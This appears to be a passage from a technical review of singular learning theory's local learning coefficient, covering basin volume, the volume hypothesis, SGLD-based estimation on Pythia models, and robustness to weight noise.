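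A third explanation is that random rays almost never run along the degenerate directions. This comes from analyzing the method and is not a finding from the paper. Suppose the cost is quadratic near the trained weights. Along any ray that isn't perfectly flat, the cost grows as the square of the distance, so r is proportional to √ε and r^d to ε^(d/2). The average over any fixed set of such rays is then also proportional to ε^(d/2), however many flat directions there are. Preconditioning with a fixed map doesn't change this exponent, and neither does the Gaussian measure as long as the rays are short compared with its width.

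We can check this on the loss w₁², for which d/2 = 1 but λ = 1/2. The near-optimal region is a strip, and half of its area lies along rays that reach the far ends of the strip. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, these make up 0.64% of all rays, so a sample of 100 rays has about an even chance of missing them all. At 10⁻⁸, the chance that the sample includes even one is below 1%. All the other rays have lengths proportional to √ε, so measuring the slope with them would give 1 instead of 1/2. With 1,000 weights, half of them completely flat, the chance that a random direction has less than 1% of its squared length in the curved half is roughly 1 in 10^350.

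Pythia stores a separate list of 256 input weights for each of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scherlis and Belrose computed the divergence on 10,926 tokens of text, so the lists for at least 39,000 tokens had no effect on it. Those lists contain about 10 million of Pythia's 31 million weights. If the divergence is quadratic in the remaining 21 million, the true slope can't be above about 10 million, but d/2 is about 15 million. So at least for Pythia, the rays must have missed many flat directions.

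The slope is therefore not evidence that these networks are regular. By the same reasoning, the basic method mostly measures the Hessian trace, which is the sum of all the curvatures. For a quadratic cost, the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths is 2εd divided by this trace. A volume computed from typical rays can therefore rank two networks by their curvature without reflecting how degenerate they are. Preconditioning improves the estimate but doesn't remove this limitation.

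### The volume hypothesis

Much of the interest in basin volume comes from the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to explain why neural networks generalize. Under this hypothesis, the weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well occupy far more volume than those that fit it but generalize poorly, and training tends to end up in a region with probability roughly proportional to its volume.

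Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of training ending in region A instead of region B as

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio).

The density ratio compares how strongly training concentrates on typical points of each region. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training draws a random sample from the Bayesian posterior, and the density term is zero for regions with equal loss. They think this is probably false. Even on a quadratic loss, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum exponentially faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, so the density within a basin depends on more than the loss. A weaker version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term.

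Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the second claim directly. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method.) They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network, stopped each copy once it classified the whole training set correctly, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test set occurred. They then estimated how often the same pattern would occur among random weights that fit the training set. The two frequencies agreed closely for several architectures, even though the random-weight probabilities of different patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The smaller differences that remained depended on the optimizer and its settings. The random-weight estimates used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

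The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that the resulting networks generalized worse than networks trained by SGD. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* that the weight settings that fill most of the low-loss volume usually generalized better than the ones SGD reached, especially in narrow networks.

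Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the second group had used far more training data. They tested amounts in between, using networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Volume here is the number of weight settings. To estimate this number for each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that avoids combinations in proportion to their estimated counts. When the walk visits all combinations equally often, the avoidance factors give the counts. For their smallest architecture, the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly compares with that of gradient descent as follows.

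| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Most of the other comparisons followed this trend, but in a deeper network on MNIST the gap went back up from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Gradient descent was ahead in every case, so volume explains part of the generalization but not all of it. These results don't show whether the gap would close with much more data.

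Whether the first claim holds also depends on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, the claim fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

Fan and colleagues' results separate the two claims in another way. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured all the resulting basins on the same small training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained only on that small set always had the largest basin, as the second claim predicts. But the networks trained on more data had smaller basins and generalized far better. On MNIST, a network trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% test accuracy, against 67.5% for one trained on 60 images. So a large basin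 does not guarantee good generalization. On two other tasks, including modular arithmetic, training did not always find the largest basin. Fan and colleagues reply that many small basins can together have more volume than one large basin. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by measuring basins one at a time.

### Does training prefer a low coefficient or a low curvature?

Singular learning theory predicts that, given enough data, Bayesian learning favors low λ among solutions of equal loss, but Wang and Murfet (2026) say in *Patterning* that applying the theory to SGD is a hypothesis.

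Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a possible mechanism. He studies how weights move along a valley of zero loss when the loss pulls them downhill very strongly and random noise pushes them equally in all directions. His example covers w₁²w₂⁴, from the previous section. Weights that start on the w₂ axis, where λ = 1/2, wander until they reach the origin, then stay on the w₁ axis, where λ = 1/4. In general, the motion he calculates leads to points with lower and lower coefficients. He has not proved that the process converges to this motion, and the noise in real SGD is stronger in some directions than in others.

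An earlier result by Li and colleagues (2022) covers smooth valleys with positive curvature in every direction across them. The exponent λ is the same all along such a valley, but noisy gradient descent still drifts to where the curvature is lowest. The preferred points therefore differ from the others in the constant c, whereas in Larsson's example they differ in the exponent.

Wang and Murfet tried to change the outcome of training by changing the coefficients. They trained small transformers to decide whether brackets match. Two rules fit all the training data. A network can check that the brackets nest properly, or just count whether there are as many opening as closing ones. Accuracy on held-out sequences shows which rule a network has learned, because it is near 1 for nesting and near 0 for counting. The average accuracy of 100 networks trained on the original data was 0.310.

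Wang and Murfet first added training examples that raised the estimated LLC of the nesting solutions and left that of the counting solutions almost unchanged. All 100 retrained networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Wang and Murfet then added other examples that should have raised the coefficient of the counting solutions, but the estimates fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. This still moved the gap in favour of nesting, so the theory predicted that more networks would nest, and the average accuracy rose to 0.497. Both experiments successfully predicted which solution SGD would favour, but they don't isolate the coefficient as the cause, because new examples also change the gradients at every step of training.

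### Grokking as selection between basins

Grokking is delayed generalization. A network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply on new data although its training accuracy has hardly changed. In Cullen and colleagues' analysis, the network first memorizes the data in a basin with a high λ and later moves to a generalizing basin with a low λ, to which the Bayesian posterior gives more weight. The theory ranks the basins but does not predict when the network will move.

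Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo a prime number p and tracked the estimated LLC throughout training. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimate, averaged over 100 random starts, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data climbed. They computed the estimate from the training data only, so the test examples could not have influenced it.

Their exact formulas don't support the ranking, however. For this network they give λ = 80,896 for the generalizing solution and at most 27,136 for the memorizing one. The order is reversed because the second calculation freezes the first layer and counts only the second layer's weights, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The case for a falling coefficient therefore rests on the measured curves. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so only comparisons at fixed settings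 are meaningful.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also treats grokking as a slow move to a larger region, but it considers the total volume of all generalizing solutions instead of the exponent at one of them. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), generalizing solutions occupy much more volume than memorizing ones and nothing blocks the way to them, yet the AdamW optimizer spends a long time among the memorizing ones. The analogy is to a liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize and sets as glass. A conference abstract on the same work reports that an optimizer based on Wang–Landau sampling eliminated the delay. If this is right, volume determines where the network eventually settles, but is a poor guide to its location for a long time before then.

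Fan and colleagues also trained networks on modular arithmetic, and found that the estimated basin volume shrank steadily throughout training, including while the networks began to generalize. This seems to contradict both accounts.

The difference between exponent and constant may explain part of the conflict. Ray estimates respond mainly to curvature, and Cullen and colleagues also tracked a curvature measure, the Hessian trace. After their networks had generalized, the trace began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling. A solution can become more degenerate in some directions and steeper in others, and ray estimates of its basin volume would then shrink even as λ fell. But during the transition, the trace fell along with the LLC, while the volumes that Fan and colleagues measured were already shrinking. The two groups used different networks and scaled the weights differently, and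 no one has yet measured both quantities on the same training run.

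## The coefficient as a response to thermal noise, and how it is estimated

Random rays are a poor way to measure degeneracy because they almost never run along a basin's flat directions. If the weights instead take a random walk while the loss keeps pushing them back, they move far in the directions where the loss stays low and only a little where it rises steeply, without our having to identify those directions first. The average excess loss along such a walk gives an estimate of λ. Urdshals and colleagues describe this kind of sampling as the only approach that currently scales to large networks.

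### From volume to average loss

The tempered distribution gives each weight setting w in the small ball around w* a probability proportional to exp(−τK(w)). This form comes from physics, where a body at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Here the excess loss K(w) corresponds to the energy and 1/τ to the temperature, so τ is called the inverse temperature. A higher τ concentrates the distribution closer to the minimum.

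The normalizing constant of this distribution is

Z(τ) = ∫ exp(−τK(w)) dw.

The integrand depends on w only through its excess loss, so we can sort the weight settings by excess loss and integrate over that instead. The volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is V′(ε)dε. If V = cε^λ, then V′ = cλε^(λ−1), and

Z(τ) = cλ ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−τε) dε = c Γ(λ+1) τ^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions. The volume law holds only for small ε, but at high τ the exponential makes everything else negligible, so we can run the integral to infinity. If m is above 1, the substitution ε = s/τ turns log(1/ε) into log τ − log s. The first term dominates at high τ, which gives the general result

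Z(τ) ≈ C τ^(−λ) (log τ)^(m−1).

Differentiating log Z with respect to τ brings a factor of −K into the integral. The result is −⟨K⟩, where ⟨K⟩ is the average excess loss under the tempered distribution. Hence

τ⟨K⟩ ≈ λ − (m−1)/log τ,

which tends to λ as τ grows. The constant C disappears in the differentiation, so the absolute size of the basin doesn't affect the limit. For the pentagon and hexagon solutions of the toy superposition network, with coefficients of 7 and 8.5, the average excess losses at τ = 10,000 would be about 0.0007 and 0.00085.

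Integration by parts shows that, at finite τ, τ⟨K⟩ is exactly a weighted average of the volume law's slope λ(ε) over all tolerances ε, with weights V(ε)e^(−τε). These weights peak near ε = λ/τ, so choosing τ also chooses a tolerance. For the earlier example w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂², whose true coefficient is 1, τ⟨K⟩ is 0.50 at τ = 10⁴, 0.75 at 10⁶ and 1.00 at 10⁸.

### What each direction contributes

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½μu², where μ is the curvature. The tempered distribution of u is then a bell curve with variance 1/(τμ), so the average loss is ½μ · 1/(τμ) = 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives 1/2 for any curvature, a result physicists call the equipartition theorem. At τ = 10⁴, the weight varies by about 0.001 along a direction of curvature 100 and by about 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.01, but both directions add the same amount to the average loss.

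The same calculation gives 1/4 for a direction in which the loss grows as u⁴ and 0 for one in which it doesn't grow. Both values match the earlier results for volumes.

μ cancels only because the noise adapts to the loss. The section on Gaussian noise covers a different experiment, which adds the same amount of random noise to every weight, so that steep directions cause most of the increase in loss.

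Where valleys cross, the logarithm makes convergence slow. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the case u²v² exactly when a Gaussian of width h confines both weights around the crossing. To leading order,

τ⟨K⟩ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(ln(16τh⁴) − 0.577).

With τ = 10⁴ and h = 2, this is 0.43 instead of 0.5. Narrowing the Gaussian to h = 0.2 lowers the exact value to 0.31, so the value depends on the width as well as the temperature.

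### A second formula, from the variance

When m = 1, the excess loss of a sampled network follows a gamma distribution, with density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−τε). Its mean is λ/τ and its variance is λ/τ², so we can also estimate λ from the variance of the losses, using the limit of τ² Var(K). Cai credits this formula to Imai, who proposed it in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ under the usual assumptions of the theory. In the physical analogy, a system whose energy is λT absorbs λ units of energy per degree, so λ is a heat capacity. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) develops this parallel for Bayesian models.

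An advantage of the variance formula is that it doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged. The mean formula subtracts that loss and multiplies any error in it by τ. In Cai's test on u² at τ = 10⁴, an estimator that used the lowest noisy loss on the path as its reference gave about 11 instead of 0.5. An error of only 0.001 in the reference loss is enough to cause this.

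Its weakness is measurement noise. Researchers usually compute the loss of a sampled network on a small random batch of data, and the variance formula multiplies the resulting noise by τ². In the same test the noise added 6.25 to the answer. Cai removes it by evaluating each sampled network on several batches, measuring how much the results disagree, and subtracting that part. The corrected estimate was 0.58. (Most of the remaining excess comes from the sampler's step size.)

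The correction can reverse the apparent trend. In five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, the uncorrected variance fell from 801 to 559 between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected variance rose from 180 to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

Neither formula gives λ at a point that isn't a minimum. On a linear loss, the mean formula gives a negative number, and the variance formula gives a positive number of the same size. After one epoch, when the digit networks were still learning fast, the mean formula gave −3,161.

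### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues turned the mean formula into a practical estimator. They replace the population loss with the training loss L_n, and the small ball with a Gaussian penalty that keeps the samples near the trained solution. The probability of a setting w is then proportional to

exp(−τL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where the localization strength γ sets how tightly the penalty holds the weights. The LLC estimate is

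λ̂ = τ [⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w*)].

The temperature τ = n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, comes from Watanabe. At that temperature, the average of nL_n equals the free energy to leading order, which is nL_n(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n therefore leaves λ. For a million examples, τ is about 72,000.

No one can compute the average exactly for a large network, so they sample with SGLD. Each step changes the weights by

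Δw = (η/2) [−τ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η ξ,

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one batch of data and ξ is fresh random noise with variance 1 in every weight. The first term pushes the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards w*, and the third spreads them out in all directions equally. A run starts at w*, takes a few hundred steps or more, usually discards the early ones and averages the loss over the rest. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The method reuses the training data both to find w* and to measure the loss around it, which is not quite legitimate, but Lau and colleagues saw no harm from it in their experiments.

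Three settings determine what comes out.

According to Cullen and colleagues, a higher inverse temperature τ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but the samples move less and the result is noisier. If τ is too low, the samples may leave the basin. Chen and Murfet note that researchers often set τ to values other than n/log n simply because the sampler behaves better there. Watanabe's theorem allows any fixed multiple of n/log n in the limit of infinite data, but with finite data the choice of multiple changes the estimate.

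The **localization strength γ** sets the penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Without this penalty, a long enough run would drift away along the flat directions. If γ is too high, the penalty limits the weights before the loss does, and the estimate is too low.

**Step size η.** For a direction of curvature μ and a weak penalty, the update above gives ½/(1 − ητμ/4) instead of 1/2. At ητμ = 0.2 this equals 0.526, and Cai measured 0.528 in a matching test. At ητμ = 4 the run diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the sampler must run until the gentlest direction settles. If the curvatures differ by a factor of 1,000 and we accept a 5% error in the steepest direction, this takes about 10,000 steps. Preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size, can reduce that number considerably.

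The estimate is also too low if w* isn't quite at a minimum, because the sampler finds lower losses nearby. The error is τ times the difference between the loss at w* and the loss at the minimum. With a single quadratic direction and a weak penalty, the estimate is negative if the loss at w* is more than 1/(2τ) above the minimum. Estimates in language models can still be stable, possibly in part because w* is much closer to a minimum of the coarser loss that Chen and Murfet describe than to a minimum of the real loss.

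### Tests against known values

Researchers can check estimates on deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi derived formulas for their coefficients. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 100 outputs has 2,000 weights. Mixing the hidden units with any invertible 10 × 10 matrix, and undoing the mixing in the next layer, leaves the function unchanged, which gives 100 flat directions. If the data require all ten hidden units, λ is therefore 1,900/2 = 950, compared with 1,000 for half the parameter count. If the data need fewer hidden units than the network has, λ is lower still and harder to calculate exactly.

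Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found it accurate. This is good evidence that the method works at scale when the sampler has suitable settings. It is weaker evidence for language models, because the redundancy of a linear network comes largely from exact symmetries, which make some directions completely flat. Trained transformers have curvatures of every size, down to very small ones, so the estimate depends on how small a curvature must be to count as flat.

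For other networks, researchers can only check whether the estimates are plausible. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet18, on CIFAR-10) with different optimizer settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum are all thought to favour simpler solutions, and they gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero.

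### What a finite setting measures

For a quadratic loss we can work out the estimate exactly at any setting. Write the penalty as a Gaussian of radius r around the trained solution, so that γ = 1/r². In a direction of curvature μ, the loss confines the weight with strength τμ and the penalty with strength 1/r². The variance is 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and τ times the average loss, summed over all directions, is

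λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this formula as a reference for estimates on a language model. The formula is a soft count of directions. A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²), exactly 1/4 if it equals 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if it is far below. τ and r matter only through the product τr², which equals τ/γ.

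If a solution has 10 steep directions of curvature 100 and 1,000 gentle ones of curvature 0.1, all the curvatures are positive, so λ = 1,010/2 = 505.

| τr² | From the 10 steep directions | From the 1,000 gentle ones | Mean formula | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 45 | 50 | 9.0 |
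| 10 | 5.0 | 250 | 255 | 130 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 455 | 460 | 418 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 495 | 500 | 495 |

The estimate ranges from 0.5 to 500 for the same solution, with perfect sampling and an exactly quadratic loss. It never levels off at 5, the value at which the steep directions would count fully and the gentle ones wouldn't count, even though the curvatures differ by a factor of 1,000. There are so many gentle directions that their small contributions add up to more than those of the steep directions before the steep ones reach their full contribution.

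At the low end, λ̂ is approximately ½τr² times the Hessian trace, so it measures total curvature, as the ray estimates of basin volume do, and doubling every curvature would double it. It is only at the high end that λ̂ depends on the number of curved directions and not on how curved they are.

The variance formula gives lower estimates than the mean formula until τr² is large. For any loss, the mean estimate minus the variance estimate equals the rate at which the mean estimate changes with log τ. If the two agree, the mean estimate has therefore levelled off, at least near that τ. At τr² = 1, the mean formula gives 50 and the variance formula gives 9, a clear sign that the mean estimate would keep rising at higher τ.

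Chen and Murfet's theorem limits curvature to γ/τ, or equivalently 1/(τr²). In the quadratic case, every direction with curvature below this limit contributes less than 1/4, so the theorem covers only runs where, in every direction, the penalty confines the weights more strongly than the loss does.

In a short run, the weights may never reach the edge of the region that the penalty allows. Noise alone spreads each weight by about √(ηs) after s steps. If this is well below r, the length of the run determines how far the weights move, and γ has little effect.

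### How far the samples move in a real language model

Ji and colleagues checked how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 released training checkpoints. The model's task was to complete nested brackets. In some runs SGLD moved the weights of the whole network, and in the others it moved only those of a single attention head (of 128) or MLP block (of 16).

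To judge whether a sampled network still does the same thing as the trained one, they defined a region around the trained weights in which the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most 0.02, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its size, measured by the root mean square of its entries. The points a quarter and half of the way from the trained weights to the sample must also pass these tests.

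They then ran SGLD on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, twice for each of the 24 combinations. The second column below gives the median distance moved, as a multiple of the typical weight. The last column gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint, averaged over the run. The trained model's own loss on closing brackets is 1.38 nats.

| Setting | Distance moved | Runs ending inside the region | Loss during the run |
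|---|---|---|---|
| Their first sweep: τ = 1.77, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| τ = 636, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| τ = 636, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| τ = 1,700, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| τ = 1,700, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| Strong localization: γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first sweep, the sampled networks barely worked as language models. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The loss gradient's contribution to each step was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise, so the weights diffused. The penalty also had little effect, because for an attention head γ = 0.012 allows a radius of about 9, while 160 steps of noise spread each weight by only 0.06.

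The four middle rows use γ = 100, the value in the standard software for these estimates, and the first two of them also use τ = n/log n, which is 636 for the 5,475 scored positions. With the smaller step size, the full model's average loss fell below the trained model's, because the gradient steps had in effect fine-tuned the network on the small batch of bracket strings. The estimates were negative in nearly all of the 24 combinations, with medians of −172 at τ = 636 and −544 at τ = 1,700. With the larger step size, the full model and the MLP blocks diverged.

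Stronger localization doesn't solve the problem. To hold the weights to a twentieth of their typical size, γ must be about 700,000, and at that strength the loss has a negligible influence on the samples. They come from the penalty's Gaussian and carry almost no information about the basin's shape beyond its average curvature. Ji and colleagues conclude that one has to restrict the samples to the region directly, because no sampler setting does so.

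### A count that keeps growing

They therefore drew weights from a narrow Gaussian, discarded any that fell outside the region and weighted the rest by exp(−τK). K is now the divergence from the trained model's predictions, so the trained weights are an exact minimum. Within the region the loss was very nearly quadratic. At a radius of 0.025 times the typical weight, the average loss differed from its quadratic approximation by 0.04%.

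Reweighting works only when τ times the spread of K is below about 1. In that range the tempered distribution nearly matches the original Gaussian, and the estimate equalled ½τr² times the Hessian trace to within 0.4%. A separate sampling run at the final checkpoint, using a different method and τr² = 10, ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. At these settings, an LLC estimate adds no information beyond the trace.

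For higher τ, Ji and colleagues measured the spread of curvatures for every component at every checkpoint and put it into the soft-count formula. (They measure r in multiples of the typical weight, so these values of τr² aren't comparable with those in the worked example.) A tenfold increase in τr² would multiply the estimate by 10 if every direction were still below the threshold, and would leave it unchanged if all the curved directions were already counted. Increasing τr² from 10⁴ to 10⁵ and then to 10⁶ multiplied the estimate by about 4 each time, and the next two tenfold steps multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, as the many tiny curvatures began to count. By the formula, the estimate must eventually level off at half the number of non-zero curvatures, but it didn't come near that value over the range they tested.

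So no temperature in the tested range gives λ for this model. An estimate gives roughly half the number of directions steeper than a threshold the researcher chose. Quartic directions and other finer forms of degeneracy, which distinguish λ from a count of curvatures, barely affected the estimates. At τr² = 10⁴ the median correction for them was 0.03% of the estimate, because the samples were close to the trained weights, where the quadratic part of the loss dominates. The correction was bigger at larger radii, but at those radii many samples left the region.

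The count is still informative. Over training, changes in the count tracked changes in how much deleting a component worsened the predictions, with a median rank correlation of 0.40. This relationship was specific to each component, whereas the Hessian trace mostly followed a trend shared across the whole model. But for the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, the correlation was only 0.09.

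The study covers one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the match between the estimates and the effects of deleting components at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The runs that left the region were short and used small batches and a sampler without preconditioning, so they don't prove that every published estimate has the same problem. Still, they show that studies should report how far the samples moved, which few have done.

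### The settings of the Pythia compression study

The largest comparison of LLC estimates with practical compression comes from Urdshals and colleagues, and the sections on noise, quantization, pruning and factorization all draw on it. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same large text collection, the Pile, in the same order. For each model they took checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training seemed to become unstable.

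At each checkpoint they compressed or disturbed the network by increasing amounts until the loss rose by a fixed tolerance. The amount at that point is the critical compression level. The main tolerance is 0.5 nats, where many of the loss-compression curves bend upwards. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. They then compared the critical level with the LLC estimate at the same checkpoint.

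For the estimates they used these settings:

- inverse temperature τ = 30 and localization strength γ = 300
- four runs of 200 steps each, or 100 steps for models of a billion weights or more
- batches of 32 texts, each 2,048 tokens long
- a preconditioned version of SGLD, with step sizes from 10⁻³ for the smallest model down to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest

One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single H200 processor. The estimates rose smoothly during training, except in the three smallest models.

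The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which is less surprising given the soft-count formula. With τ/γ = 0.1, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute even 1/4, so a model could have millions of gently curved directions that add little to the total. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that the true λ is low.

The samples' average excess loss, which is the estimate divided by τ, is more worrying. At τ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks were on average 3.3 nats worse than the trained one, and an estimate of 200 means 6.7 nats. Both are far above the compression tolerance of 0.5 nats and cover a large part of the gap between the trained network and random guessing. The penalty also allows large changes in the weights. A typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.024 in size, by the figures of Ji and colleagues, while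 γ = 300 lets a weight that the loss doesn't constrain vary by about 0.058. Urdshals and colleagues don't report how far their samples moved, and with so few steps they may not have reached the limit that γ sets. But the losses alone imply that the samples went well beyond the region where the network behaves as before.

If the samples are that bad, the estimate can rise during training simply because the trained model gets better. Suppose every sampled network has a loss of about 10 nats, whatever the checkpoint. Then λ̂ = τ(10 − L_n(w*)), which grows as the trained loss L_n(w*) falls. Ji and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their first sweep of the full model, where the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the trained loss was 0.99 over all checkpoints. From step 2,000 onwards, a constant sample loss explained only 18% or 49% of the variation in the estimate, depending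 on the version of the task. The compression study starts at step 2,000, so the effect may be modest there, but no one has tested it with that study's settings.

Urdshals and colleagues describe several problems with estimating the coefficient. The mathematical guarantees for SGLD require long runs with shrinking steps, and some of the other conditions don't hold for all neural networks. The only temperature with a firm theoretical basis, β = 1/log n, didn't give stable estimates in their setting. The estimates also change with the temperature, a dependence they say nobody fully understands, and they describe the values for large networks as unrealistic. For these reasons they compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, assuming that the bias then affects all of them alike. They also treat the comparison with compression as a test of the estimates, because compression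 gives an independent measure of complexity for models whose true λ is unknown.

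## Robustness to Gaussian noise and other weight changes

A network with a low λ tolerates thermal noise in its weights, but it may not tolerate other small disturbances, because most don't adapt to the loss as thermal noise does. The increase in loss from random errors of equal size depends on how steep the loss is in each direction, and λ mostly counts the directions without regard to steepness.

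### Average and worst-case damage

Add an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every weight, and write δ for the list of errors. Close to the trained solution, where the loss has no slope, the excess loss is

K(w* + δ) ≈ ½ Σ H_ij δ_i δ_j,

where H is the Hessian and the sum runs over all pairs of weights. The errors on two different weights are independent, so their product averages to zero, while the square of each error averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the average rise in loss is

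⟨K⟩ ≈ ½σ² Tr(H).

The Hessian trace Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. Lau and colleagues derive the formula when they compare their estimator with the flatness measures of PAC-Bayes theory. This theory bounds a network's error on new data by averaging over randomly perturbed copies of the network, and its flatness measures usually assume Gaussian noise of equal size on every weight. The formula also holds at a checkpoint that isn't quite a minimum, because δ and −δ are equally likely, so the effect of any slope averages out.

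An adversary who can choose any weight change of length up to ρ would move the weights in the direction of largest curvature, which raises the loss by ½ρ² times that curvature.

Noise of size σ on d weights has a total length of about σ√d. Random noise of length ρ therefore raises the loss by ½ρ² times the average curvature, on average, while the worst change of the same length raises it by ½ρ² times the largest curvature. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The trace is about 2,000, so the average curvature is 0.002. Random noise then raises the loss by about 0.001ρ², and the worst change raises it by 50ρ², which is 50,000 times as much. The increase from a single draw of noise typically differs from the average by only about 20%, so testing the network with random noise would not reveal the worst case.

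The ten steep directions cause half of the cost of random noise in this example. They contribute only 5 to λ, which is 500,000.

Large language models show a similar gap. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for the most damaging direction by taking gradient steps on the weights, keeping the total change as long as typical Gaussian noise. Most directions are safe, but the loss rose steeply along the direction found for every model and capability tested. The search may miss the worst direction, so the true worst case is at least as bad.

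### Same λ and same volume, different tolerance

The excess losses w₁² + w₂² and 100w₁² + 0.01w₂² are both regular with λ = 1. At tolerance ε, the near-optimal region of the first is a disc of radius √ε, and that of the second is an ellipse with half-widths √ε/10 and 10√ε. Both regions have area πε, so the two solutions have the same near-optimal volume whenever ε is small enough for the ellipse to fit. Both also have an average excess loss of 1/τ under the tempered distribution.

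Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both weights raises the loss by an average of 2σ² at the first solution and 100.01σ² at the second. If the average rise can be at most 0.01, σ can be as large as 0.071 at the first solution but only 0.010 at the second. The worst weight change of length ρ raises the loss by ρ² at the first solution and 100ρ² at the second.

The basin's volume depends on the product of the curvatures, while the average increase in loss from Gaussian noise depends on their sum. If two curvatures start equal, multiplying one by 100 and dividing the other by 100 leaves the product unchanged but makes the sum about 50 times as large.

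A solution with a lower λ can be more fragile. For the earlier loss 1000w₁², λ is only 1/2, but Gaussian noise of variance σ² raises the loss by 1,000σ² on average.

If the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, as in these examples, λ is half the number of curved directions, and we can write the cost of noise as

⟨K⟩ ≈ λ · μ̄ · σ²,

where μ̄ is the average curvature over the curved directions alone. So λ predicts which of two solutions is more robust if μ̄ is about the same for both. Otherwise the difference in steepness can outweigh the difference in λ, and curvatures in trained networks range over many orders of magnitude.

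### Changing coordinates

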